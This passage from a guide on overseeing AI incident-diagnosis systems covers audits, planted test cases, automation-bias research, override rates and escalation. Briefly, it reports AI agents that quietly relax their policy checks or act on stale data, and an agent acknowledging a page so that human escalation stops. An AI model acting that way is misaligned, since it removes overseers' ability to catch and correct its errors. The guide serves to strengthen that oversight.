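A link to the record an AI system cites is not enough, because the record may be normal. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) measured how often signals in a bank's system looked abnormal when nothing was wrong. The memory clean-up logs of four application servers crossed the alarm threshold in 82–87% of fault-free periods. When these logs appeared during an incident, the server that wrote them was the cause in only 8–15% of cases. An AI system could cite such a log accurately and still have no grounds for its diagnosis. Each cited signal should therefore come with a note of how often it looks abnormal when nothing is wrong.

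Reviewers need to look for contradictions beyond the evidence that the AI system collected. Bi and colleagues describe a case in which an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. The shopping cart service then began to fail, and its error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Flow-of-Action, a published agent, chose a standard procedure that never reads logs and named the cart as the cause. The cart's logs contained hundreds of lines recording that inventory had refused its connections. A reviewer who reread only the agent's evidence would have found nothing wrong, but one new query for error messages in the cart's logs would have revealed the mistake.

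Checking whether sources are current is easier to automate. A program can compare each document's version and validation date with what is running now. This would have caught the old restart guide in case 3127. Telemetry needs version numbers too. Zhao and colleagues note that log formats change between releases, so a new format can look like new behaviour.

A precondition must hold before an action is taken, whatever the diagnosis. Before a rollback, for instance, the old version must be able to read data written since the release. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineers already have mature tools for checking whether a configuration change would cut off part of a network or break a policy, but warn that a correct final configuration can still cause disruption while it is being rolled out. In case 3127, a sensible precondition for restarting the checkout would have been that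 the services it depends on were healthy. Nobody could confirm this with the collector offline, so the operator had a reason to get a second opinion.

An AI system's answers improve when developers build such checks into it. Lu and colleagues gave agents a profile of the available data before their first query, and had them review their own plan at the start and their draft answer at the end. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The agent that gained the most had previously been right in only 3.5% of cases. In the most thorough test, with 400 incidents and five runs, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, so nearly half the answers were still wrong.

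Misreading telemetry did not become significantly less common. A program can confirm that a record exists, is recent and differs from normal, but someone who knows the service may still have to judge what it means.

The checks also flag good advice. In one set of tests without the added checks, failed runs contained 3.29 types of error on average and successful runs 0.71. A centre that rejected every recommendation with even one flaw would lose many correct ones. It could instead require a second person to review a recommendation that has two or more flaws or calls for an action that is hard to undo.

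The length of the investigation is another warning sign, and it takes almost no effort to measure. In the runs that Lu and colleagues analysed, Sonnet averaged 38 rounds of queries when it failed and 31 when it succeeded, while Qwen averaged 51 and 43. The ranges probably overlap too much for length alone to show whether a given recommendation is wrong, but an unusually long investigation is a reason to look more closely.

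### Checks after action

After an operator acts, the first message back usually reports that the command succeeded. Zhao and colleagues warn that this does not show that the service recovered. In case 3127, for example, the restart itself worked.

Before acting, the operator should therefore write down what recovery would look like and how long it must last. For the checkout, recovery could mean response times within target, a normal number of waiting payments and no other service getting worse. A reasonable minimum duration is the time the fault took to appear. Release 4.2 went live at 01:40 and the alert fired at 02:10, so the operator needed to watch the checkout for at least 30 minutes after the restart, which would have been long enough to see that the recovery at 02:20 did not last.

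Even a lasting recovery does not prove that the advice was right. Traffic may have fallen overnight, an outside provider may have fixed its own fault, or a colleague may have changed something at the same time. A broken service can look healthy when few people use it, so the centre can repeat the check at the next busy period.

Some actions also destroy evidence that could later show whether the diagnosis was correct. A restart, for example, clears the memory that would have shown what was filling it. If the situation allows a minute's delay, the operator should save the logs and a copy of the memory first.

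When the AI system recommends doing nothing, there is no action to check. The centre can instead set a timer when an operator closes an alert on the system's advice. An hour later, a program repeats the original query and reopens the alert if the signal is still abnormal. This catches faults that persist or grow, but it will miss one that comes and goes.

### Checks over weeks

A centre can use planted test cases, a second method of diagnosis, complaints, input monitoring and random audits to detect whether the AI system as a whole is getting worse, which checks on single recommendations cannot show.

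A planted case is a past incident with a confirmed cause that staff feed to the AI system as if it were new. Staff already know the right answer, so they can tell within minutes whether the system's recommendation is wrong. They must first remove the case from the knowledge base, or the system may look up the answer.

The centre should run each planted case several times when it first sets up the test, to learn how much its scores vary. Bi and colleagues ran the same 90 cases three times, and Codex with GPT-6 Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%. With a model like this, a fall of 14 points from one week to the next could be chance. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the three scores lay between 86.7% and 87.8%, so a much smaller fall would suggest a real change. Planted cases reveal changes in the AI system but miss new kinds of fault, since they all come from the past.

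A centre can run a second method of diagnosis on every live case. Suppose the invented centre adds a system that is wrong in 13% of cases, like the best one in the benchmark, and that its errors are independent of the first system's. The second system would give the right answer in about 35 of the 40 cases where the first is wrong, but it would also wrongly disagree with about 125 of the 960 correct recommendations. A reviewer who read these 160 disagreements would find about 35 errors, while 160 recommendations picked at random would contain about six. The most accurate setup that Bi and colleagues tested cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes per case.

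The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. Lu and colleagues compared the kinds of error that six agents made with two different models. Similarity averaged 0.95 for the same agent with a different model and 0.77 for different agents, where 1 means an identical mix of errors. A second model that uses the same investigation method may therefore repeat many of the first model's mistakes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which the most common types of failure persisted in both weaker and stronger models.

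Agreement between two methods deserves weight only if each found its evidence independently. In the case of the unreachable inventory service, two agents with different designs both wrongly identified the cart as the cause, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the error. A purely statistical method is more independent but much less accurate. NSigma, the best one in the same benchmark, was right in 38.9% of cases. It ranked the inventory signal near the bottom because it looks for rising values and inventory's traffic had fallen.

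Complaints from customers, service owners and the next shift can expose problems that nobody thought to measure. Monitoring alone misses some serious failures. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's services for running AI models and found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74% of them. Low traffic, misconfigured alerts and missing telemetry could delay detection. Most of these incidents produced server error codes. Monitoring would probably catch a smaller share of wrong recommendations, which produce no such codes.

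People complain only about harm they notice, and a customer whose payment failed does not know that an AI system advised the operator. Staff can use complaints to detect wrong recommendations if they link each complaint to a case number and check the decision record. A rise in overrides can also indicate that operators are dissatisfied with the recommendations.

Monitoring the AI system's inputs can give a warning before any advice goes wrong. A program compares the current week with a reference period on the share of queries that return no data, the number of unfamiliar log formats, the age of the retrieved documents and the mix of services. In case 3127, an alarm for the offline collector could have gone off before the system made its recommendation at 02:14.

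Input drift does not always make the recommendations worse, and a busy centre will see some drift after every release. A more serious problem is that monitoring can miss a change when the inputs look the same but their meaning is different, for example after a team moves a service to a different database but keeps the old names. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to audit more cases, but the error rate can't be estimated well from alarms alone.

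### The outcomes nobody learns

A centre usually learns the outcome of a recommendation only if someone follows it. If an operator rejects a proposed restart and tries something else, nobody finds out what the restart would have done. The true cause may emerge later and show whether the diagnosis was right, but the proposed action remains untested. Closed alerts are a larger blind spot, because operators seldom return to them.

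This distorts every figure that a centre calculates from known outcomes. If the invented centre counted only accepted advice, it would calculate an error rate of at most 1.7%, instead of the true 4%. If ten of the 15 wrong recommendations that operators accepted were for closing an alert, and nobody reopened those alerts, the centre would know of only five errors. It might then report an error rate of 0.6% for accepted advice, about a seventh of the AI system's true rate.

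The trend in known errors can also be misleading. If the AI system became worse at recognising real faults and dismissed more of them as harmless, the number of known errors might not change for weeks, or could even fall because the centre would be acting on fewer alerts. Published research has a related problem. Zhao and colleagues note that datasets from live operations over-represent incidents that somebody detected and documented.

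The centre has to choose cases for review regardless of what happened to them, for example by auditing a random sample of all recommendations. Rejected advice and closed alerts then have the same chance of review as everything else. Collecting more outcomes from the kinds of cases already reviewed does not achieve this. A random audit still misses faults for which the AI system produced no output, which only a review of service incidents can find.

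### How many recommendations to audit

The size of the audit depends on its purpose. Suppose the centre wants to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the 15 wrong recommendations that operators accepted in a week. The chance that a randomly chosen accepted recommendation is right is 1 − 15/900. The chance that all *n* chosen recommendations are right is this figure multiplied by itself *n* times, and it must not exceed 5%:

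*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 15/900) ≈ 179

The formula treats each draw as independent, but an auditor would not pick the same recommendation twice, so 162 are enough. At 15 minutes each, even this smaller sample would take about 40 hours to review, a full week's work for one person, and would likely turn up three errors. This could be worth doing once to learn what kinds of bad advice operators miss, but it is a lot of work to repeat every week.

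An audit that watches for deterioration can be smaller. The centre picks 100 of all 1,000 recommendations each week, which takes 25 hours, and raises an alarm if it finds too many errors. At the usual error rate of 4%, it should find four on average. If the rate doubles to 8%, it should find eight. Chance makes the weekly number vary, so the centre has to choose between false alarms and missed warnings:

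| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm per week (4% error rate) | Chance of detection per week (8% error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | 10.6% | 69.7% |
| 8 errors | 4.8% | 55.3% |
| 9 errors | 1.9% | 40.7% |

With an alarm set at nine errors, the centre can expect about one false alarm a year. If the error rate doubles, the centre will take two and a half weeks on average to notice. During that time the AI system will issue about 100 more wrong recommendations than usual, and operators will accept 37 of them if their catch rate stays the same.

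Adding up several weeks of results makes better use of the same audits. Over four weeks, the centre audits 400 recommendations and can expect 16 errors at the usual rate. An alarm set at 25 errors goes off falsely in 2% of four-week periods and detects a doubled error rate in 92%. The centre can run both alarms, using the weekly one for sudden changes and the four-week one for slower or smaller changes.

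Neither alarm will reliably catch a failure confined to one rare type of advice. If a faulty document makes ten more rollback recommendations wrong each week, the overall error rate rises only from 4% to 5%, and the chance of a weekly alarm is about 6%. Rollbacks are rare and can do great damage, so it makes sense to audit all of them in addition to the random sample.

After a few months, the centre will also have enough audited cases to check the AI system's confidence scores. About 86% of the recommendations it makes with 86% confidence, as in case 3127, should be right.

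All these figures assume that the auditors are always right. If they overlooked a fifth of the wrong recommendations and marked 2% of the right ones as wrong, they would report about five errors per 100 at the usual error rate, instead of four. With the alarm set at nine errors, the weekly chance of a false alarm would rise from 1.9% to about 7%, or three to four false alarms a year, while the chance of detecting a doubled error rate would hardly change. Mismarking only 2% of the right recommendations would add this many false alarms because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones.

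Auditors will sometimes disagree even when they have a complete account of the incident. For *CloudIR-Bench*, two people with software engineering experience independently extracted the causes from finished incident reports. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.89–0.91 for the Microsoft and Google reports but only 0.63–0.64 for those from GitHub and Atlassian.

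Auditors should also define what counts as an error before the audit begins. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that scoring a diagnosis by how closely its wording matches the reference answer can hide partly wrong answers. Auditors should instead mark separately whether the recommendation named the right component, correctly explained how the fault spread and had enough evidence at the time. The measured error rate can change a great deal depending on which of these standards they use, as the OpenRCA 2.0 scores show.

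The auditor should also reach a diagnosis from the stored evidence before seeing the AI system's answer, since a fluent explanation is easy to agree with. If two auditors diagnose the same 20 of the 100 cases each week, the centre can estimate how often its auditors disagree. It can then base the alarm on the number of errors auditors report in a normal month rather than on the assumed 4%.

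## Why operators accept wrong advice and reject good advice

The operator in case 3127 accepted a wrong recommendation within two minutes because it looked the "same as last week". Operators at the invented centre also reject 75 sound recommendations in an ordinary week. Researchers have studied both errors for decades, first in aviation and more recently in medicine and security.

### Automation bias and disuse

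The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An operator who follows wrong advice, as in case 3127, makes an error of commission, while one who misses a fault because the AI system did not flag it makes an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, contrasted misuse, which is relying too much on automation, with disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse often follows a run of false alarms.

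Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on over-reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Automation bias affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

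Which error looks more common depends on whether one counts errors or compares error rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the US Military Academy and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The Academy members followed incorrect advice in only 9.0% of cases, and the public in 3.9%. The totals for the invented centre show the same pattern, with 75 good recommendations rejected and 15 bad ones accepted. But its operators reject only 7.8% of the good advice they receive and accept 37.5% of the bad.

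### Conditions that encourage both errors

People under time pressure tend to keep whichever idea came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept it.

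People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The missing memory data had this effect in case 3127.

Fluent explanations may make operators more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI-Assisted Incident Response*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a language model that attributed a communication error between graphics processors to a hardware failure. The real cause was a wrongly set environment variable, and the engineers lost thirty minutes. But a clumsily written wrong answer might have delayed them just as long. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency plausible, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

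The evidence on displayed confidence is stronger. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score did worse than people who had no assistant.

A large number of alerts can lead operators to accept wrong advice or reject good advice. A busy operator has less time to check each recommendation, and one who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real alarm too.

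### Security analysts and planted errors

The most relevant experiment for an operations centre is Microsoft's trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional security analysts and gave each a queue of 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. A control group of 52 worked without AI, and the rest received emails in the agent's order without knowing an AI was involved. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy.

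Bono prepared wrong verdicts for two emails in every queue. The agent called a real attack harmless and a harmless email malicious. Each wrong verdict came with an explanation that suited the email. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with the control group, who judged the same kinds of email unaided.

| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
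| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Flagged a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", right | Cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", right | Found the attack | 88% | 82% |

The false reassurance had a large effect, with about 26 of 56 analysts missing the attack compared with nine of 52 in the control group. The false accusation had no significant effect. Although 54% of analysts flagged the falsely accused emails, nearly as many did so in the control group, which had no advice to follow. Without that comparison, the 54% would have looked like severe automation bias.

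Bono had also told the analysts that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. These figures matched the queue exactly, so the analysts' trust was in line with the agent's average accuracy. But they could not tell from an average which of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails that the agent classifies as harmless, since they mostly agree with it, and that the agent should close these emails without review. The table also supports a more cautious conclusion, because analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly classified as harmless. They would have caught none of these if the agent had closed the emails. If the agent detects 80% of attacks, as in the experiment, analysts who review only its "malicious" verdicts find about 70% of all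 attacks. Those who review everything find about 81%, but must read 25 emails instead of five. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed attack can do.

The same choice arises at the invented centre whenever the AI system recommends closing an alert.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An AI system's recent correct advice can similarly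 lead an operator to accept a wrong recommendation, as apparently happened in case 3127.

Knowing about AI is not enough protection either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

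These effect sizes will not apply directly to a network or power-grid control room. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, compared with 4% at the invented centre. Operators may well be less alert when errors are rare.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The best-known trial in emergency dispatch found that correct alerts made little difference. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the model detected a likely cardiac arrest, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert.

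The analysis covered 654 calls in which the model correctly identified a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 93.1% of calls with a visible alert and 90.5% of calls without one, which is not a significant difference. They were no faster with the alert either, although the model identified the arrest about 20 seconds before they did.

False alarms are the obvious explanation. The model correctly cleared 97.4% of calls without a cardiac arrest, but fewer than 1% of all calls involved one, so false alerts still far outnumbered true ones. About 82% of the alerts among the randomised calls were false, so a dispatcher who had learned to doubt them was usually right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alerts also came without reasons.

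Following every alert might still have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with a full emergency response, or about 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. An individual dispatcher sees only that most alerts are wrong, so management has to decide whether recognising more arrests justifies sending the extra ambulances, and tell dispatchers what it expects.

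The trial is weaker evidence of disuse than it first appears. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, describes AI-assisted dispatch as in use around the world and cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls as evidence of its potential. An analysis of old recordings can measure how often a model is right, but it takes a live study to find out whether dispatchers act on its advice.

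### What the override rate shows

The override rate is the share of recommendations that operators reject or change. Managers like it because they can calculate it without knowing which recommendations were right. According to a post on tianpan.co, a rate below 5% means operators are approving advice without a real check, and a rate above 30% means the model is producing noise. The post gives no data for either threshold, and arithmetic shows that neither can hold for every centre.

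Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right recommendations that operators reject. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the invented centre, this is 0.04 × 0.625 + 0.96 × 0.078, or 10%. Many other combinations give 10%, as the table shows for 1,000 recommendations of which 40 are wrong.

| Operators | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
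|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented centre | 25 | 75 | 10% | 62.5% |
| Less careful | 10 | 90 | 10% | 25% |
| Rejecting at random | 4 | 96 | 10% | 10% |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 4% | 100% |

The less careful operators accept 30 wrong recommendations a week instead of 15, but a manager who watched only the override rate would notice no difference. Operators who made no mistakes would have an override rate below the 5% threshold and be accused of rubber-stamping.

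Once a centre knows the AI system's error rate from its audits, it can use the override rate to work out the largest share of errors operators could be catching. That share is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and operators override only 1%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. The upper threshold has a similar flaw. If an AI system handles only difficult faults and is wrong in 40% of cases, operators who override 30% still accept at least a quarter of its errors.

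A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, because either the advice or the operators must have changed. The decision record can help explain the change. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) recommends logging which explanations an analyst opens before acting. An operator who accepts advice within seconds, without opening the evidence, probably hasn't checked the advice.

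To measure the catch rate, the centre needs recommendations it knows were wrong. The weekly audit of 100 random recommendations finds about four, so it takes ten weeks to collect 40. If operators had rejected 25 of these, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%. A sample of this size is enough to notice a collapse in the catch rate but useless for comparing individual operators.

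A centre can get an answer sooner by planting cases in a training session, where nobody can carry out a harmful action by mistake. Operators are shown past incidents with a mixture of right and wrong advice. If twelve operators each judge ten wrong recommendations, one round produces 120 results. Most of the advice should be right, since operators who expect a trick will check more carefully than they do on shift.

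For comparison, some operators should judge the same cases without any advice, as they do in the quarterly exercises. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which the defendant never responded, counts over-reliance only in cases that unaided reviewers judged correctly. This separates the influence of the AI from the difficulty of the case. The study's reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the mistakes they missed.

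Measuring only the catch rate would reward operators who reject every recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore measures under-reliance separately, as the share of correct AI answers that people reject after first giving a different answer. The invented centre can use the share of correct recommendations that its operators reject, which is 7.8%.

An operator who rejects bad advice also has to find the right action. For example, one who declines to restart the checkout still has to find the faulty release. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion on questions where it had low confidence 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

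### Remedies and what they cost

The best-supported interface change is to show the evidence without the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine forms of AI assistance with paid online raters, who judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low and its answers were right about 60% of the time.

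When the assistant was right, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were correct in 79.3% of cases, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were correct in 64.0% of cases, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, so the evidence did no harm. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of doctors, likewise found that showing a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers.

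In case 3127, an evidence-first display would have shown the operator "payment service memory: no data" before mentioning a restart. The display cannot help if the AI system never retrieved the decisive record, as with the shopping cart logs described earlier. Its benefit may also be temporary. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had become more practised, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced it.

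The evidence for other kinds of explanation is weaker. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display alone, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the AI's verdict, and 82% with a confidence display that expanded to show a rationale. Average times ranged from 16.7 to 21.2 seconds, so the better explanations added only a few seconds. But each accuracy figure is based on 96 decisions, no group worked without explanations, and Rajhans does not report results separately for right and wrong advice.

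Asking operators for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's can keep them from anchoring on bad advice. The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues suggests how this might work under pressure. Thirty-five clinicians watched simulated trauma cases and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong, appeared only at the end, after most clinicians had chosen an answer. Clinicians switched to the wrong answer in only two of the 71 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared.

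Clinicians also tended to keep their own wrong answers. When a correct recommendation contradicted a wrong answer, they corrected it in 15 cases and kept it in 51. Overall, they still did better with the display and recommendations than without AI, and took no longer. No group saw the recommendation first, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which making an initial decision made people less willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In another cited study, done under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster and about equally accurate.

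The confidence scores in the fact-checking experiment roughly matched the assistant's actual accuracy, yet displaying them with the verdict led to over-reliance. In Rajhans's study, 42% of participants said they had glanced at the confidence display but rarely looked at the details.

Confidence scores proved more useful for deciding which cases people should check. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of several human raters for the rest, about 15% of the sentences. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence. A centre could use the same rule to select recommendations for a closer check, but it would miss confident errors such as the advice in case 3127, which had a confidence of 86%.

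The evidence for adding a second reader is mostly indirect. In the fact-checking study, unaided individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. At these raters' pace, a vote took about 13 minutes of labour per sentence, compared with two and a half for one person. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias also affects teams, so having the second person simply watch the first may not prevent errors. The second reader should reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's recommendation or the first operator's decision.

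Suppose that second readers at the invented centre spent five minutes checking each of the 900 accepted recommendations, and that they were as accurate as the first operators but made their errors independently. They would find about nine of the 15 wrong recommendations in 75 hours, or roughly eight hours per error found. They would also object to about 69 sound recommendations. This takes too much time for routine advice but could be reasonable for actions that are hard to undo.

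Making reporting easy has no comparable experimental support. tianpan.co advises recording why operators override the AI system, because the reasons can help improve it. A report button next to each recommendation would also let operators flag doubtful advice without having to write an explanation during an incident. Labels alone do much less, as the Meta case showed, because the employee knew that a bot had written the answer.

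The table shows the estimated weekly cost at the invented centre. The times per case are assumptions, which the centre would have to replace with its own measurements.

| Remedy | Where it applies | Extra time per case | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before verdict | All 1,000 recommendations | 15 seconds | 4.2 |
| Own diagnosis first | All 1,000 recommendations | 2 minutes | 33.3 |
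| Own diagnosis first | 100 that are hardest to undo | 2 minutes | 3.3 |
| Closer check of low-confidence advice | 150 with the lowest confidence | 5 minutes | 12.5 |
| Second reader | 100 that are hardest to undo | 5 minutes | 8.3 |
| Report button with a short reason | 100 overrides | 10 seconds | 0.3 |

On these figures, the centre could show the evidence first for every recommendation, add the report button, and require the operator's own diagnosis and a second reader only for the 100 riskiest recommendations. This would take about 16 hours a week. Before making the changes permanent, the centre should repeat the planted cases with the new display, and again a few months later once operators are used to it.

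## Deciding when to escalate and to whom

An operator who doubts a recommendation, or has followed one and seen it fail, has to decide whether to escalate, which means passing the decision or the suspected failure to someone with more authority or expertise. In case 3127, the checkout slowed again at 02:25, but the rollback that fixed it came only at 02:51. Staff can shorten such delays if they know beforehand what to escalate and whom to call.

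### Two parallel tracks

After a suspected recommendation failure, the centre has to restore the service and find out whether the AI system is still giving the same bad advice. A healthy service does not show that the bad advice has stopped. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes network services that keep running and look healthy while the AI agents behind them act on stale information or have quietly relaxed their policy checks.

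Microsoft, in a post on incident response for AI, recommends putting one person in command, who need not be the best technical expert. It also recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The invented centre divides the work like this:

| | Service track | Recommendation track |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Shift lead | AI platform engineer on call, or a second operator until the engineer joins |
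| First task | Limit the effect on customers | Save the decision record and warn other operators |
| Authority | Changes to the live service; switching the AI system off | Declaring advice suspect; asking the shift lead to switch the AI system off |
| Ends when | Response times and queues have stayed normal for the agreed period | Nobody can still receive the bad advice, and staff have traced earlier decisions based on it |

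One person may lead both tracks if the service has recovered or if there was no service incident, for example because the operator rejected the advice. On a small night shift, one person may have to lead both for the first few minutes. If the service is still failing and operators are still using the AI system, the centre should appoint separate leads as soon as it can. The operator who accepted the advice should not lead the recommendation track, because they would be judging their own decision.

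The two leads need each other's findings. If a second operator in case 3127 had opened the decision record at 02:25, they would have seen that the query for the payment service's memory had returned no data. The shift lead would then have known that nobody had ruled out the payment service, whose new release was 45 minutes old, and could have ordered the rollback much sooner. Before searching for similar cases, the AI platform engineer in turn needs to know that the rollback succeeded, which showed that the diagnosis was wrong.

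Both leads can write to one timeline under the same case number and speak every 15 minutes. They should also speak before anyone changes or switches off the AI system, since the shift lead may be relying on it to group alerts.

Each track needs its own page, meaning an automatic call to the person on duty. *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026), a blog post, explains that acknowledging a page marks the incident as having an owner, so the page stops and the escalation timer resets. If an AI agent acknowledges it, the calls stop even though no person has taken charge. The centre can let AI agents add notes to a page but allow only people to acknowledge it.

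### Scoring severity

Severity determines whom the centre calls and how quickly. Meghnagi and colleagues argue that it should reflect the data and resources an AI system could have reached, as well as what the system did. They cite a method from the security organisation OWASP that scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and takes the highest score as the overall severity. The invented centre uses the same rule with five factors that suit bad advice:

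| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | None, or staff time only | Some customers delayed | Many customers unable to pay | Money or data lost for good |
| Possible harm | Wasted staff time | One service slow or briefly down | Payments down for an hour or more | Money or data lost for good |
| Reversibility | Undone in minutes | Undone within a shift | Undone only by correcting records one by one | Cannot be undone |
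| Decisions affected | 1 | 2–9 | 10–99 | 100 or more |
| Still producing advice | No | Not known | Yes | Yes, and the AI system acts on it alone |

The harm a failed recommendation can cause depends on what the person or system acting on it has permission to change. The invented centre's AI system cannot change anything itself, so the relevant permissions are those of the operators who receive its advice.

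At level 1, staff record the failure for the weekly review. At level 2, they tell the AI platform team on the next working day. At level 3, they call the AI platform engineer immediately, and at level 4 they also call the head of operations. A legal duty to notify the authorities may set further deadlines.

Three cases show how the table works, starting with case 3127. In the second, the AI system recommends rolling back the service that stores payment records to a version that would destroy everything written since the release. The operator notices this and declines. In the third, the AI system dismisses an alert about a late batch of refunds as a duplicate. The operator closes the alert, and 200 customers get their money a day late.

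| Factor | Case 3127 | Rejected rollback | Late refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Possible harm | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Decisions affected | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Still producing advice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Severity | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Case 3127 reaches level 3 only because the collector is still offline and the old restart guide is still in the knowledge base. It scores 2 for decisions affected because the operator's reason, "same as last week", suggests an earlier case.

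The rejected rollback gets the highest severity although it did no harm, because another operator could receive the same advice an hour later and accept it. The call to the head of operations can be short, since the only urgent decision is whether to suspend rollback advice. Staff should rescore a case as they learn more, and keep the highest score for the post-incident review.

Scoring the factors separately has some experimental support. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of restarting a database and clearing a cache, each with a 70% chance of success. The restart could affect far more of the system and is much harder to undo, which a single success score would hide. The paper's method therefore checks three risks separately, any one of which can block the action: how far its effects could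 spread, whether it can be undone, and how uncertain the prediction of its outcome is.

On a test system of 41 services, 18.3% of the repairs chosen from a standard runbook failed or made matters worse, compared with 11.2% under this method. Combining the three risks into one score raised the method's rate to 15.2%. The faults were artificial and the training data came from a simulated operator, so the improvement may be larger or smaller in a real centre.

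### Triggers that need no judgement

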